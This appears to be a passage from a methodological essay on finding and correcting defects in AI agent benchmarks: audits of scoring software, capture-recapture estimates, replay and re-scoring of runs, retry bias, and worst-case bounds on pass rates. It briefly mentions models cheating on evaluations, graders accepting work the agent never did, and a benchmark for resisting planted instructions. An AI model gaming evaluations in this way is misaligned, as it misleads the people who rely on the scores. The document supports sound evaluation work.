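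Defects are harder to find in long transcripts, and some evaluations now use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that condenses such a transcript into an outline of what the agent did, with links to the original messages, so that a person can go straight to a suspicious passage. But reading transcripts, however carefully, cannot reveal faults that leave no trace in them, such as the one that Gilda and Gilda found only by searching their database.

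### Bugs in the audit itself

Audit software can also be faulty. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked five safety benchmarks by editing the questions and observing how the scores changed. Scores should not change when only the formatting does, but they often should when the meaning changes. They ran two small open models on 200 questions per benchmark, recorded the problems in their own pipeline, and sorted them into five failure modes.

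- An edit never reaches the scorer. The scorer built its prompts with separate code that nobody had updated, so on two benchmarks one kind of formatting edit changed nothing at all. A model would have looked perfectly stable.
- The software cannot read the answers. It extracted answers from free text by pattern matching, which worked for only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA. It counted the rest as wrong.
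- The scoring contradicts the benchmark's rules. In CrowS-Pairs, which tests for social stereotypes, the software treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice. A score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness and meant an almost total preference for stereotypes.
- The margin of error ignores pairing. Each edited question belongs with its original, but the software resampled the two groups separately, which distorts the uncertainty of the difference between them.
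- The statistic does not suit the benchmark. The audit's main measure rewarded models for changing their answers when an edit swapped one demographic group for another. On BBQ, a test of social bias, a fair model should keep the same answer, so a low value could mean a broken benchmark or a fair model.

Li and colleagues introduced one of these faults while repairing another. Their new scorer for ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, searched the model's 50 most likely next tokens for the two possible labels. Usually neither label appeared, so the scorer defaulted to the more common class, and the measured effect of formatting edits dropped to exactly zero. They noticed the fault only when they looked at the underlying probabilities.

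This single case study cannot show how common such faults are, but it shows that a repair can add a new fault while fixing an old one. That matters to anyone who plans to correct scores with a repaired pipeline. Li and colleagues now recommend that every repair come with an inspection of the scorer's raw output and a test that fails on the old code.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for defects if two finders search the same pipeline independently.

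Suppose finder A reports 40 defects, finder B reports 30, and 20 of them coincide. B found 20 of A's 40, so B's recall appears to be about one half. B's 30 defects should therefore be about half of the total:

total ≈ (A's defects × B's defects) / defects found by both = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together A and B found 50 different defects, so about 10 remain.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a defect that A found than one that A missed. Suppose the pipeline has another 40 defects that neither finder can detect, perhaps because both read only transcripts and these defects leave no trace there. A and B would report the same numbers, so the estimate would still be 60. The real total would be 100, with 50 defects unfound instead of the estimated 10.

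The estimate can come out too low even if no defect is invisible to both finders. If some defects are easier to spot, both finders will tend to report those, and their reports will overlap more than they would by chance.

It is unclear whether anyone has applied capture-recapture to AI evaluations, but some published audits contain the counts it needs. Mohl and colleagues had people and two AI reviewers examine the same transcripts, so the formula can be tested on their data. With these data, it estimates the number of affected runs instead of the number of defects.

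| Problem | GPT-5.4 found | Sonnet 4.6 found | Both found | Either found | Estimated total | Total according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the model | 52 | 32 | 31 | 53 | 53.7 | 62 |
| Unclear answer format | 14 | 12 | 10 | 16 | 16.8 | 20 |
| Passing by guessing | 18 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Broken tools | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The estimate is too low in every row, although the last two rows are too small to show much. In the first row, it implies that the reviewers missed about one affected run, but people had found nine more. The real shortfall is probably larger, because Mohl and colleagues deliberately oversampled flagged runs and the people who labelled the sample could see what the reviewers had flagged. Both choices make runs the reviewers missed less likely to appear in the final column.

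With more than two finders, the defects that only one of them found are especially informative. A formula from the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number still hidden as

f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₁ is the number of defects that exactly one finder reported and f₂ is the number that exactly two reported. The BIXBench results from Tu and colleagues can serve as a test. The five models found 20 of the experts' 24 issues exactly. Only one model found each of five issues, and exactly two models found each of another four. The formula gives 25 / 8, or about three hidden issues, when the true number was four.

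That good result depends on what counts as a match. With partial matches included, at least two models found each of the 23 issues, so f₁ is zero and the formula predicts that no undetected issues remain. But all five models missed one issue, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". The test also cannot count defects that both the experts and the models missed.

The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro would be poorly suited to this purpose because both covered only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so their overlap gives no information about the other 445. Gabor's random sample would be more useful. Of the tasks Gabor found broken, the share that the filter had also flagged would estimate the filter's recall. But Gabor and OpenAI both used language models to read the tasks, so they might have overlooked the same defects.

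The estimate can also be too high. An auditor that reads task files and one that reads transcripts will find partly different kinds of fault, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. False alarms also raise it, because they add to each auditor's count but seldom coincide, so someone has to confirm the findings before counting them. Two similar language models are more likely to miss the same faults, so their estimate is best read as a minimum. Evaluators can test more directly for what auditors miss by planting faults and by having people read a random sample of unflagged runs.

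## When can affected runs be re-scored exactly?

After fixing a defect in the code, an evaluator can correct old results from the stored records alone if the defect affected only steps after the model's last action.

In that case a correct grader would have received exactly the same work, so the evaluator can run the repaired grader on the stored records and get the score a correct pipeline would have given. The same is true of faults in analysis code. Re-scoring can't repair a run if the fault changed the task text, a tool's output or a time limit, because the model might have acted differently without the fault.

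Re-scoring is simplest when the grader needs only the model's final answer. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has a command that can apply a new grader to a finished log without calling the model again, and by default it keeps the old scores next to the new ones (UK AISI, *Scoring Workflow*). If the new grader is a language model, its scores may vary slightly between passes. Re-scoring against a wrong answer key reproduces the error. To correct the key, *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), whose tasks come from telemetry logs, has a separate operation that recomputes the reference answers from the source data.

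Some graders inspect an environment, such as a database, that no longer exists by the time someone finds the bug. To re-score the run, the evaluator has to rebuild that environment by replaying the run's recorded actions.

Some graders score submissions while the model is still working on the task. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes an Inspect agent that can make several attempts at a task. The grader checks each attempt, and the model continues if the grader marks a submission wrong. If the grader rejects a correct submission, the evaluator can still restore the right result from the stored submission, because a correct pipeline would have ended the run there with a pass. If the grader accepts a wrong submission, the run ends too early, and nobody can know whether the next attempt would have succeeded.

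### Replaying 4,320 customer-service runs

In some τ-bench runs, Chen's pipeline read the database too late, after the grader had left the reference solution in it. Chen used replay to correct these runs. τ-bench's own scores were unaffected. Chen describes the defect as an integration failure, since the unsafe side effect was in τ-bench and the late read was in Chen's pipeline.

Chen constructed a run, without using a model, in which the agent changes nothing in the database and says goodbye. The old code recorded a database pass for this run, and the repaired code does not. The run proves that the defect can create a false pass, but it doesn't show how many false passes the defect created.

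Chen could not regenerate the runs, because the provider offers neither a fixed random seed nor permanent model versions. Instead, Chen replayed each run's stored tool calls in order on a clean database, then compared a hash of the final database (a short fingerprint of its contents) with the reference solution's hash. τ-bench also requires certain text in the agent's replies. The defect did not affect that check, so Chen kept its recorded results.

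A replay can also go wrong, for example if the database starts in a slightly different state, so Chen tested for this in two ways. First, in 137 runs the agent had hit the step limit and never passed through the faulty code, so the recorded verdicts were already right. The replay reproduced all of them. Second, all 33,402 tool outputs from the replay matched the recorded outputs character for character.

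Matching tool outputs show that the database behaved the same way wherever the agent looked, while the 137 verdicts also test the final comparison. Those verdicts were probably mostly failures, because the defect should have turned every run outside the 137 into a database pass. That would leave 126 failures and 11 passes among the 137.

The overall pass rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, with 1,244 runs changing from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. This one-way change is what we would expect from a defect that reads the reference solution, so it supports Chen's diagnosis. The drop varied across the 30 tasks, with a median of 19.1 percentage points and more than 40 points on nine tasks.

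| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

After the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6). Its lead over Qwen3.7-Plus in the faulty scores had been 0.28 points, well within the margin of error. The top two corrected scores differ by 1.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so it is still unclear which of those two models is better. Replay removed the defect's effect exactly, but the uncertainty from testing on 30 tasks remains.

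### Planting faults in the grader

Chen also built a set of eight checks that could have caught the defect before any model ran. Five test properties that any grader should have. For instance, grading a run must not change the database, and grading the same finished run twice must give the same verdict. The other three use known answers: a run that accomplishes nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and the grader must accept an allowed alternative spelling.

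To measure how well the checks work, Chen planted 21 variants of seven kinds of fault in the grader, including one that always passes the agent and one that ignores the database. Chen tried each variant on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and on a small artificial set of tasks, for 63 combinations. In six of these, Chen's test cases could not distinguish the faulty grader from the correct one. The checks detected 54 of the other 57 and raised no false alarm on the repaired grader.

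All three misses involve the same variant, a grader that suppresses its own internal errors. One check examines what a grader does after such an error, but because this grader suppressed the error, the check recorded "not applicable" instead of a violation. Evaluators who use checks like these should probably treat an unexpected "not applicable" as unresolved.

Chen wrote all 21 variants, so 54 out of 57 measures how well the checks detect those faults, not how many unknown faults they would find.

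The method did not transfer to AppWorld, another benchmark for agents that use tools, because the known-answer checks need the correct final state of the environment. AppWorld builds that state only inside its own program, and an outside program can't reconstruct it from the recorded calls. Three of the 21 held-out tasks looked usable at first, but only because of faulty reconstruction. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld, although Gao and Zhou (2026) could still bound its scores from stored evidence, which doesn't require the correct final state.

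Replay also requires that the pipeline stored the tool calls in a form another program can execute, and that the evaluator can reset the environment to its starting state. If nobody saved that state, the evaluator may be able to infer it from the transcript. *Trace2Eval* (2026) does this for real coding sessions, using an AI agent to rebuild the user's files and software. It counts a rebuild as successful if replaying the original tool calls reproduces their recorded results. A second AI agent judges whether the results match, which is a looser standard than Chen's character-for-character comparison.

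### Running graders again on saved work

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-graded saved work without knowing of a particular bug in advance. They reran each task's own grader on the outputs of five agents on 108 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. They could not do this for 11 tasks because those graders do not work offline. Running a grader five times on the same output always gave the same verdict.

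But the new verdicts often differed from the recorded ones. Many differed only because Sediqin and colleagues did not count partial credit as a pass. Excluding those, 36 of the 102 recorded passes became failures, between two and nine per agent, and eight recorded failures became passes. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, 16 of 172 passes became failures and no failure became a pass.

Consistent verdicts show that a grader is repeatable, but the offline conditions may still differ from the original ones. A missing file or a newer software package would produce the same wrong verdict five times in a row. Chen's 137 unaffected runs provided a control for this. Without such a control, either the original grading or the re-grading could be wrong when the two disagree, so the 36 lost passes are better read as cases to investigate than as confirmed false passes.

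### When the model has seen the fault

Small changes in what a model reads can noticeably change its score. Chen translated parts of τ-bench's retail environment into Chinese without changing the tasks or grading. The success rate was 5.2 points higher than in the English runs when only the tools' error messages were translated, and 9.6 points higher when only the tool descriptions were. The English runs came from an earlier period, so changes at the provider may explain part of the difference.

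*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares sensitivity to prompt changes with run-to-run variation. With temperature set to zero, repeating the same test on three model services changed the outcome of 0.7% to 2.7% of the items. Changing the prompt moved the results roughly 11 to 58 times as much. A garbled tool description or a misleading error message could have a similar effect, which an evaluator can't remove by re-scoring the old transcript.

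The evaluator needs fresh runs, but not necessarily from the beginning, because everything the model did before it encountered the fault is still valid. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a system that continues a recorded run from a chosen point. SymTrace restarts the agent program and supplies the recorded model responses and tool results up to that point, then switches to the live model and tools. Before supplying each recorded result, it checks that the program has made the same request as in the original run, and stops if the requests differ. An evaluator could use the same procedure to insert a repaired tool at the point where the old one first malfunctioned.

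Everything after the switch is a new sample. Luan and colleagues tested this on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on web tasks. SymTrace always reproduced the recorded part exactly, but the same failure recurred in only 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when they restarted the task from the beginning. Most runs had only two or three recorded steps to reuse, and the outside world had sometimes changed. In one case, Wikipedia's interface worked normally in the original run but returned a rate-limit error during the replay.

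A changed outcome after the switch could therefore be due to the repair or to chance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) separates the two with a placebo. The benchmark tests whether a model can rescue a failed run by replacing one action. It restores the environment to the step before that action, confirms that every replayed tool output matches the record byte for byte, replaces the action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also continues the run five times with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the success rate with the replacement. For a pipeline defect, the same design would compare continuations with the faulty tool to continuations with the repaired one.

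Canale and Soulis also checked how stable the recorded outcomes were. They kept a failed run only if at most 20% of its placebo continuations succeeded, and a successful run only if at least 80% did. Of 143 candidate runs, 40 did not qualify, even though the failed candidates had already failed again in repeated attempts.

### The bias from rerunning only failures

If fresh runs are necessary, it may seem natural to repeat the failures and leave the passes alone. This raises the score even when there is no bug. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each task. In 100 runs it passes about 50. If the evaluator gives each of the 50 failures one more try, about 25 of them pass, and the score becomes 75%. For a pass probability p, the score after one retry of every failure is

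p + (1 − p) × p

With up to r retries it is 1 − (1 − p)^(r + 1), so three retries would raise 50% to almost 94%.

The effect is usually smaller on a real benchmark, because a retry doesn't change the result on tasks that a model always or never passes. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports results for 150 tasks, each run eight times. The model passed 77 tasks every time and never passed 28. Its overall pass rate was 68.3%, and two runs of the same task both passed about 63% of the time. Retrying each failure once would therefore add about five points to the pass rate, compared with about 22 points if every task had a 68.3% chance of success.

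Luan and colleagues reran both failures and successes at temperature zero. They restarted each of the 536 failures up to three times without repairing anything, and 37 (6.9%) passed. They also repeated 54 earlier successes three times each, and 85 of those 162 attempts failed. Repeating only the failures would have added 37 passes without revealing that the earlier successes failed about half the time when repeated.

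The same pattern appears in the study by Sediqin and colleagues, who ran 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times with each of the five agents. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed score band (pass, partial or fail) between runs. Among these tasks, recorded passes tended to score lower when repeated, and recorded failures tended to score higher. These changes nearly cancelled out across all tasks, and the average change was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating only the failures would have captured the increases and missed the decreases.

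The bias also occurs when the bug is real and the evaluator knows it can only cause failures. Suppose a fault stops 20 of 100 runs at random, and the model would pass half of all runs in a working pipeline. Of the 80 unaffected runs, 40 pass, so the recorded score is 40%, with 60 failures. After repairing the pipeline, the evaluator can choose which runs to repeat.

| Runs repeated after the repair | Expected score |
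|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| All 60 recorded failures | 70% |
| Only the 20 runs that the fault stopped | 50% |
| All 100 runs | 50% |

Repeating all the failures overestimates the score because 40 of them were genuine, and the model gets a second chance at each. Repeating only the 20 stopped runs gives the right score, but the evaluator must be able to identify them, for example from an error message in the log.

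It also matters that the fault struck at random. Suppose instead that a memory limit stops ten of the 50 runs that would have failed, and none that would have passed. This is plausible, since Anthropic found that most runs that crashed in its Terminal-Bench experiment would have failed anyway. If the evaluator repeats only the ten stopped runs, about five pass, and the score rises to 55% even though the fault changed no results. Repeating every run the defect could have affected, including those that passed, avoids this error.

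UK AISI's *Handling Errors* gives a similar warning about Inspect's automatic retries. If certain inputs trigger errors more often, the model gets more chances at them, which may raise its success rate on those inputs. The documentation advises evaluators to check afterwards whether the retried runs' results differ significantly from the rest. That comparison can reveal a problem, but it can't measure the bias by itself, because the inputs that trigger errors may also be unusually hard or easy.

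Automatic retries are meant for temporary problems, such as a network interruption. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes these from defects that require a change to the code, inputs or environment. Repeating a run without that change exposes the model to the same fault again.

Evaluators should select runs that show evidence of the fault or that the defect could have affected, and never select them by score. They should set this rule before seeing the new results and accept each new result, better or worse. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training of AI agents, includes most of this in its test protocol. Under this protocol, evaluators may retry an attempt only if an infrastructure fault invalidated it, and they must use the same task, model version and random seed. They must keep every retry in the record. Agent mistakes, refusals and exhausted token budgets still count as failures.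 If a task stays unavailable, evaluators must report the evaluation as incomplete rather than drop the task from the total.

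## What can be concluded when affected runs cannot be repaired?

When an evaluator can neither re-score nor repeat the affected runs, it can still bound the score by counting every doubtful run first as a failure and then as a pass, as Epoch AI did for its 16 missing SWE-bench Verified tasks.

Suppose the pipeline recorded N runs. P of them are sound passes, which the defect could not have affected. Another U runs are unresolved, because they are within the defect's reach and nobody can establish how they should have ended. The rest are sound failures. A correct pipeline would have recorded the P sound passes plus however many of the unresolved runs really succeeded. That number is at least 0 and at most U, so the correct score lies in the range

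[P / N, (P + U) / N]

This is the worst-case bound, and its width is U / N, the unresolved share of the runs. Deriving it requires no information about the unresolved runs except their number, so it holds even if the defect affected mainly hard or easy tasks.

### An example with 400 runs

Suppose model A passed 120 of 400 runs, a recorded score of 30%. A defect could have affected 30 of the runs, including 18 of the recorded passes. The other 102 passes are sound, so the correct score is between 102/400 (25.5%) and 132/400 (33%), depending on how many of the 30 runs should have passed.

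The range narrows if the evaluator knows which kind of error the defect causes. If it can only create false passes, the 12 affected runs that failed are real failures and only the 18 passes are in doubt, so the range is 25.5% to the recorded score of 30%. If the defect can only create false fails, the 18 passes are real and the range is 30% to 33%.

Evaluators have to work out from how a bug operates whether it could have raised or lowered the score. The τ-bench defect that Chen repaired could only create false passes, so the recorded score would have been an upper limit on the correct score even if replay had been impossible.

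### What dropping the affected runs assumes

A simpler option is to drop the 30 affected runs and score the other 370, which gives Model A 102/370, or 27.6%. This score is correct only if the affected runs would have passed at the same rate as the rest, which means about eight passes out of 30.

There is some reason to doubt that, because the pipeline recorded passes in 60% of the affected runs and only 27.6% of the others. The defect may have created the extra passes, or it may have affected tasks that are easy for model A. If all 18 passes are genuine, the correct score is at least 30%, and dropping the runs makes the score at least 2.4 points too low. But if the defect is a memory limit that mostly stops runs already heading for failure, as Anthropic found on Terminal-Bench, the correct score is close to 25.5%, and dropping the runs makes it about two points too high.

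Dropping runs can also distort comparisons. Suppose one model crashes the pipeline on tasks it can't solve, while another fails the same tasks without crashing. If the evaluator drops crashed runs, those tasks count against only the second model.

### Comparing two models

Suppose model B passed 140 of its 400 runs, and the defect could have affected 30 of the 400, including 20 recorded as passes. The other 120 passes are sound, so model B's true pass rate is between 30%, if all 30 affected runs should have failed, and 37.5%, if they all should have passed. This range overlaps with model A's, so the recorded five-point lead does not prove that model B did better.

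| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The defect could cause either kind of error | 25.5% to 33% | 30% to 37.5% |
| It can only create false passes | 25.5% to 30% | 30% to 35% |
| It can only create false fails | 30% to 33% | 35% to 37.5% |
| Affected runs would have passed at the same rate as the rest | 27.6% | 32.4% |

Model B has 18 more sound passes than model A, so model A can be ahead only if it really succeeded in at least 19 more of its doubtful runs than model B did. That is possible while all 30 are in doubt. If the defect can only create false passes, model A has at most 18 successes among them, so it could tie with model B but not beat it. If the defect can only create false fails, model B is certainly ahead.

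Close scores are common on real leaderboards. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the score gaps between neighbouring agents in the top ten were smaller than the errors in the benchmark's tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. The order of these neighbours was therefore weakly supported even before anyone looked for grading errors.

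### When the stored evidence is incomplete

Runs can be unresolved even without a known bug, because the stored files may not show whether the agent did what the benchmark credits it with. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote a checklist for each task, based on the benchmark's own definition of success, and checked the stored record of each run against it. A run counts as a pass if the evidence supports success, a fail if the evidence contradicts it, and unknown otherwise. The worst-case formula then gives the range of scores that the evidence supports.

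| Benchmark | Reported score | Range supported by the evidence | Unknown runs | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% | 2 |
| τ³-bench retail (customer service) | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% | 24 |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0 |
| AgentDojo (resisting planted instructions) | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% | 4 |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% | 2 |

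A conflict is a disagreement between the benchmark's verdict and the stored evidence. Because of conflicts, a reported score can lie outside its own range, as three of the five reported scores do. In the retail benchmark, only one of 300 runs was unknown, so the range is very narrow, but the reported score is six points above it. That benchmark's grader could accept runs in which the agent had not carried out a required action.

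AndroidWorld has the opposite problem. Its records often lack the phone's final state, so the outcomes of half the runs are unknown. Only about 32% of the runs with enough evidence passed. Since the reported score is 61%, the benchmark must have passed roughly 90% of the unknown runs. A likely reason for the difference is that one broken requirement is enough to prove a failure, whereas proving a success takes evidence on every requirement. Missing evidence would then leave successes unresolved more often than failures. Dropping the unknown runs would cut the score to about half the reported figure, mostly because the pipeline didn't save the necessary evidence.

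The records evaluators keep also affect the verdicts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested two AI judges, Codex and Claude, with and without screenshots of the runs. Removing the screenshots flipped 12 of Codex's verdicts and 13 of Claude's, and roughly halved the number of false fails that either judge detected. A judge that lacks evidence may therefore give a different verdict instead of answering "unknown", so counting only the "unknown" answers would make the range too narrow.

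### When the range is a true bound

The formula can be applied to any set of label counts, but the resulting range is guaranteed to contain the success rate only under two conditions, set out in *AGENTEVAL* (Ruiqi Gao, 2026). Every unresolved run must have a definite outcome, success or failure, even if nobody knows which, and the verdicts on the resolved runs must be correct. If each unresolved run could also have succeeded or failed regardless of the others, both ends of the range are possible. If some could not, the range is still valid but may be wider than necessary.

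In one of Gao's experiments, agents completed 30 runs in small simulated workplaces, with 23 passes, two failures and five unresolved runs. Counting the unresolved runs first as failures and then as passes gives a range of 76.7% to 93.3%. In those five runs, the agent asked for a clarification it needed to prepare a document, but the experiment withheld the reply. Because the reply would have determined what the document should contain, there is no fact about whether the agent met that requirement. The range therefore reflects the number of unresolved runs and does not bound a success rate.

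The other experiment used 192 runs in which an agent had to process a return in τ-bench's retail environment. Independent checks had established 187 successes and five failures. Gao hid the evidence for 96 of the runs, leaving 92 successes and four failures visible. The success rate could then be anywhere from 47.9%, if every hidden run had failed, to 97.9%, if every one had succeeded. This range is a true bound because each hidden run had a definite outcome. Its midpoint, 72.9%, is not a best guess, and the actual rate of 97.4% was near the top of the range. Dropping the hidden runs would have given 95.8%, which is close to the actual rate in this case because nearly all the hidden runs were successes, like the visible ones.

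Gao also removed essential fields from copies of all 192 records. The ordinary checker then marked every run as failed because the fields it needed were missing. A version that first tested whether each record was complete marked every run as unknown. A pipeline without an "unknown" category can therefore wrongly fail runs when evidence is missing.

The bound on a known defect's effect applies only if each affected run would otherwise have had a definite outcome. A run in which a tool broke partway through meets this requirement, because it would have ended in a pass or a fail in a working environment. But there may be no correct verdict to recover when a task's instructions allow two incompatible readings. Evaluators can remove such a task for every model, as long as they report that the score now covers a smaller test.

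They also have to decide which runs belong in N. Two further runs in Gao's simulated workplaces ended in a technical error, and Gao left them out of the 30. Counting them as unresolved would widen that range to between 71.9% and 93.8%.

The requirement for correct verdicts on the resolved runs is harder to verify, because unnoticed faults may have affected those runs too.

### When nobody knows which records are wrong

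Evaluators may have a limit on how many records are wrong without knowing which ones. Economists have long faced this problem with surveys, where some people answer incorrectly and the data do not show who. Let p be the recorded pass rate and L the largest share of records that could be wrong. Every false pass raises the recorded rate above the true one, and every false fail lowers it, so

true rate = p − share of false passes + share of false fails

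The two shares add up to at most L. The true rate is lowest if all the errors are false passes and highest if they are all false fails, so it lies in the range

[p − L, p + L]

cut off at 0 and 1. This result goes back to Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. Their 1992 working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, proves that the range is tight, meaning that no narrower one follows without further information.

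Suppose model A's evaluators know that the defect struck 30 of the 400 runs, but the logs do not show which. Then L is 7.5%, and the range is 22.5% to 37.5%, twice as wide as the 25.5% to 33% they get when they can identify the runs. Marking each affected run in the logs therefore halves the uncertainty, even if nobody can repair the runs.

Horowitz and Manski also give a narrower range for errors that are independent of the true outcome, meaning that the fault is equally likely to strike runs that really succeeded and runs that really failed. Suppose it strikes a share e of the records, and the pipeline marks a share r of those as passes. The untouched records then have the same true pass rate q as the whole set, so

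p = (1 − e) × q + e × r

q = (p − e × r) / (1 − e)

Nobody knows r, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and e is at most L. Putting in the extreme values gives

[(p − L) / (1 − L), p / (1 − L)]

again cut off at 0 and 1. For model A this is 24.3% to 32.4%. The upper end is the case in which the fault turned every record it struck into a failure, as an outage might if the pipeline counted every lost connection as a wrong answer.

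It is a strong assumption that whether a bug affects a run is independent of whether the run truly succeeded. This may be reasonable for a random outage, but it fails for a grader that rejects correct answers in an unusual format, because that grader makes mistakes only on successful runs. Dropping affected runs relies on the same assumption. If it holds and the evaluator can identify the 30 affected runs, the other 370 give an unbiased estimate, and no worst-case range is necessary.

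Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, starts from the chance that a true outcome gets the wrong label. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip Sequencing*, show that this leads to the same two ranges. For yes-or-no outcomes, the narrower range holds if at most a share L of the true successes and at most a share L of the true failures are mislabeled. An evaluator can test this condition by checking successes and failures separately.

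Real pipelines may have several defects with different directions and limits. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for combining such information. For pass-or-fail runs, the unknowns are the shares of true passes, false passes, true fails and false fails. "At most 7.5% of records are wrong" and "there are no false fails" are both linear constraints on these shares. A standard program can then find the lowest and highest true rates that satisfy all the constraints. These two constraints put model A's true rate between 22.5% and 30%. Evaluators can add or remove an assumption to see how much the range depends on it, without deriving a new formula each time.

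### Where the error limit comes from

The limit L has to come from evidence other than the scores, because a table of passes and failures is compatible with any number of errors. The most direct way to set it is to count the runs that used the faulty code. If 30 of 400 runs used it, that defect can have corrupted at most 7.5% of the records. Any other defect needs its own limit, and the sum of the limits is an upper bound on the share of records corrupted by all of them.

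Evaluators can also have people check a random sample of verdicts and estimate L from the errors they find, or they can borrow a figure from earlier studies. Manski and Molinari borrowed figures for a survey in which 7.3% of older men said they received help with bathing. One earlier study compared patients' answers about daily activities with nurses' answers and suggested that at most 36% were wrong. Another interviewed people twice and suggested at most 17%. Those studies covered different people and questions, so Manski and Molinari used the figures only as a rough guide and tried a range of values, including 15% for a survey that asks everyone about bathing directly.

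If this survey also recorded 7.3%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 22.3%, or from 0% to 8.6% if errors are independent of the true answer. The lower limit is zero in both cases because the assumed error rate is larger than the recorded rate. Similarly, if a model passes 2% of its runs on a pipeline that could be wrong in 5% of them, all of its passes might be false, or its true pass rate might be as high as 7%.

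An error rate measured on other models may not apply to a new one. A grader that rejects unusual formats might be wrong in 1% of one model's runs and 10% of another's. The share of tasks that an audit finds broken can't be used directly as L either, because it is too high if the grader often scores broken tasks correctly and too low if the audit missed faults.

### Adding sampling error

Model A's range of 25.5% to 33% applies only to the 400 runs that took place. A claim about how often the model would succeed in other runs, or on similar tasks, also has to allow for chance. In the handbook chapter *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) distinguishes what could be learned even with unlimited data from the uncertainty due to a finite sample.

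If the 400 runs are independent, the usual 95% margin is about 4.3 points at the lower end and 4.6 at the upper end, which widens the range to roughly 21% to 38%. With 4,000 runs and the same share unresolved, the range would be about 24% to 34.5%. Even an unlimited number of runs would not narrow it past 25.5% to 33%, because the defect would leave the same share in doubt.

Runs are often not independent. As Ruiqi Gao points out, repeating a task or rewording its instructions does not create a new independent task. If the 400 runs are ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, the margin for a claim about similar tasks will usually be much wider than the one calculated here. If L comes from a sample of checked verdicts, the evaluator should use a cautious upper estimate, since the sample may by chance contain unusually few errors.

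### Are these ranges too wide to be useful?

AndroidWorld's range covers 50 points. Reporting a single number instead would require a further assumption, such as that the unresolved runs resemble the rest. Horowitz and Manski argue that the case for a single estimate is unclear when the data and assumptions only limit a quantity to a range.

The width of the worst-case range also shows how much evidence is missing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) uses such ranges to rate how well merchants' websites work for AI shopping agents. Each site is given twenty tests, such as whether it states the total price, and each result is pass, fail or unknown. The formula is the same as for runs, except that some tests count more than others.

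A hotel and a subscription service both scored 50 out of 100 on the tests that had an answer. At the hotel, a barrier against bots hid every offer and policy page, so only 15% of the tests by weight had an answer, and the score across all the tests could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5. At the subscription service, 90% had an answer, so the range was 45 to 55. An AI assistant then read the hotel's site through an ordinary browser with a person present, which raised the hotel's share of answered tests to 95% and narrowed its range to 52.5 to 57.5.

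The same change of browser at an airline shows a limit of this comparison. The declared bots' possible scores ranged from 0 to 85, but the ordinary browser, with full coverage, scored 90. It could exceed the bots' range because it got past the barrier and so passed some access tests that the bots had really failed. The range limited only what the bots would have scored with complete evidence. Similarly, a bound on a model's damaged runs does not limit its score with a different scaffold.

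de Valois-Franklin and colleagues withhold a ranking if coverage is below 90% overall or below 80% in any of five groups of tests. Of 330 merchants that they assessed automatically, only 115 met this standard with at least one type of bot. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule for runs with missing evidence, though the thresholds are proposals that nobody has yet validated.

When no more evidence is available, assumptions can narrow a range. Molinari recommends adding them one at a time and reporting the result at each step, and describes a study of British wages that did this. Wages are observed only for people who work, so the researchers began with worst-case ranges, then added the assumption that people with higher wages are more likely to work. Readers who rejected that assumption could still use the wider range. METR has likewise reported results under three different ways of treating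 runs in which a model cheated.

A wide range can also be enough to answer a particular question. Measurement error and missing answers affect poverty statistics, and *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error* (2009) computes ranges for ten European countries to examine which comparisons between them are sensitive to these problems. Two countries with wide ranges can still be ranked if the ranges do not overlap. Model A's range shows that it passed more than a quarter of its 400 runs and no more than a third, although the range is too wide to settle whether model A beats model B.

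## How many outputs must be checked, and which ones?

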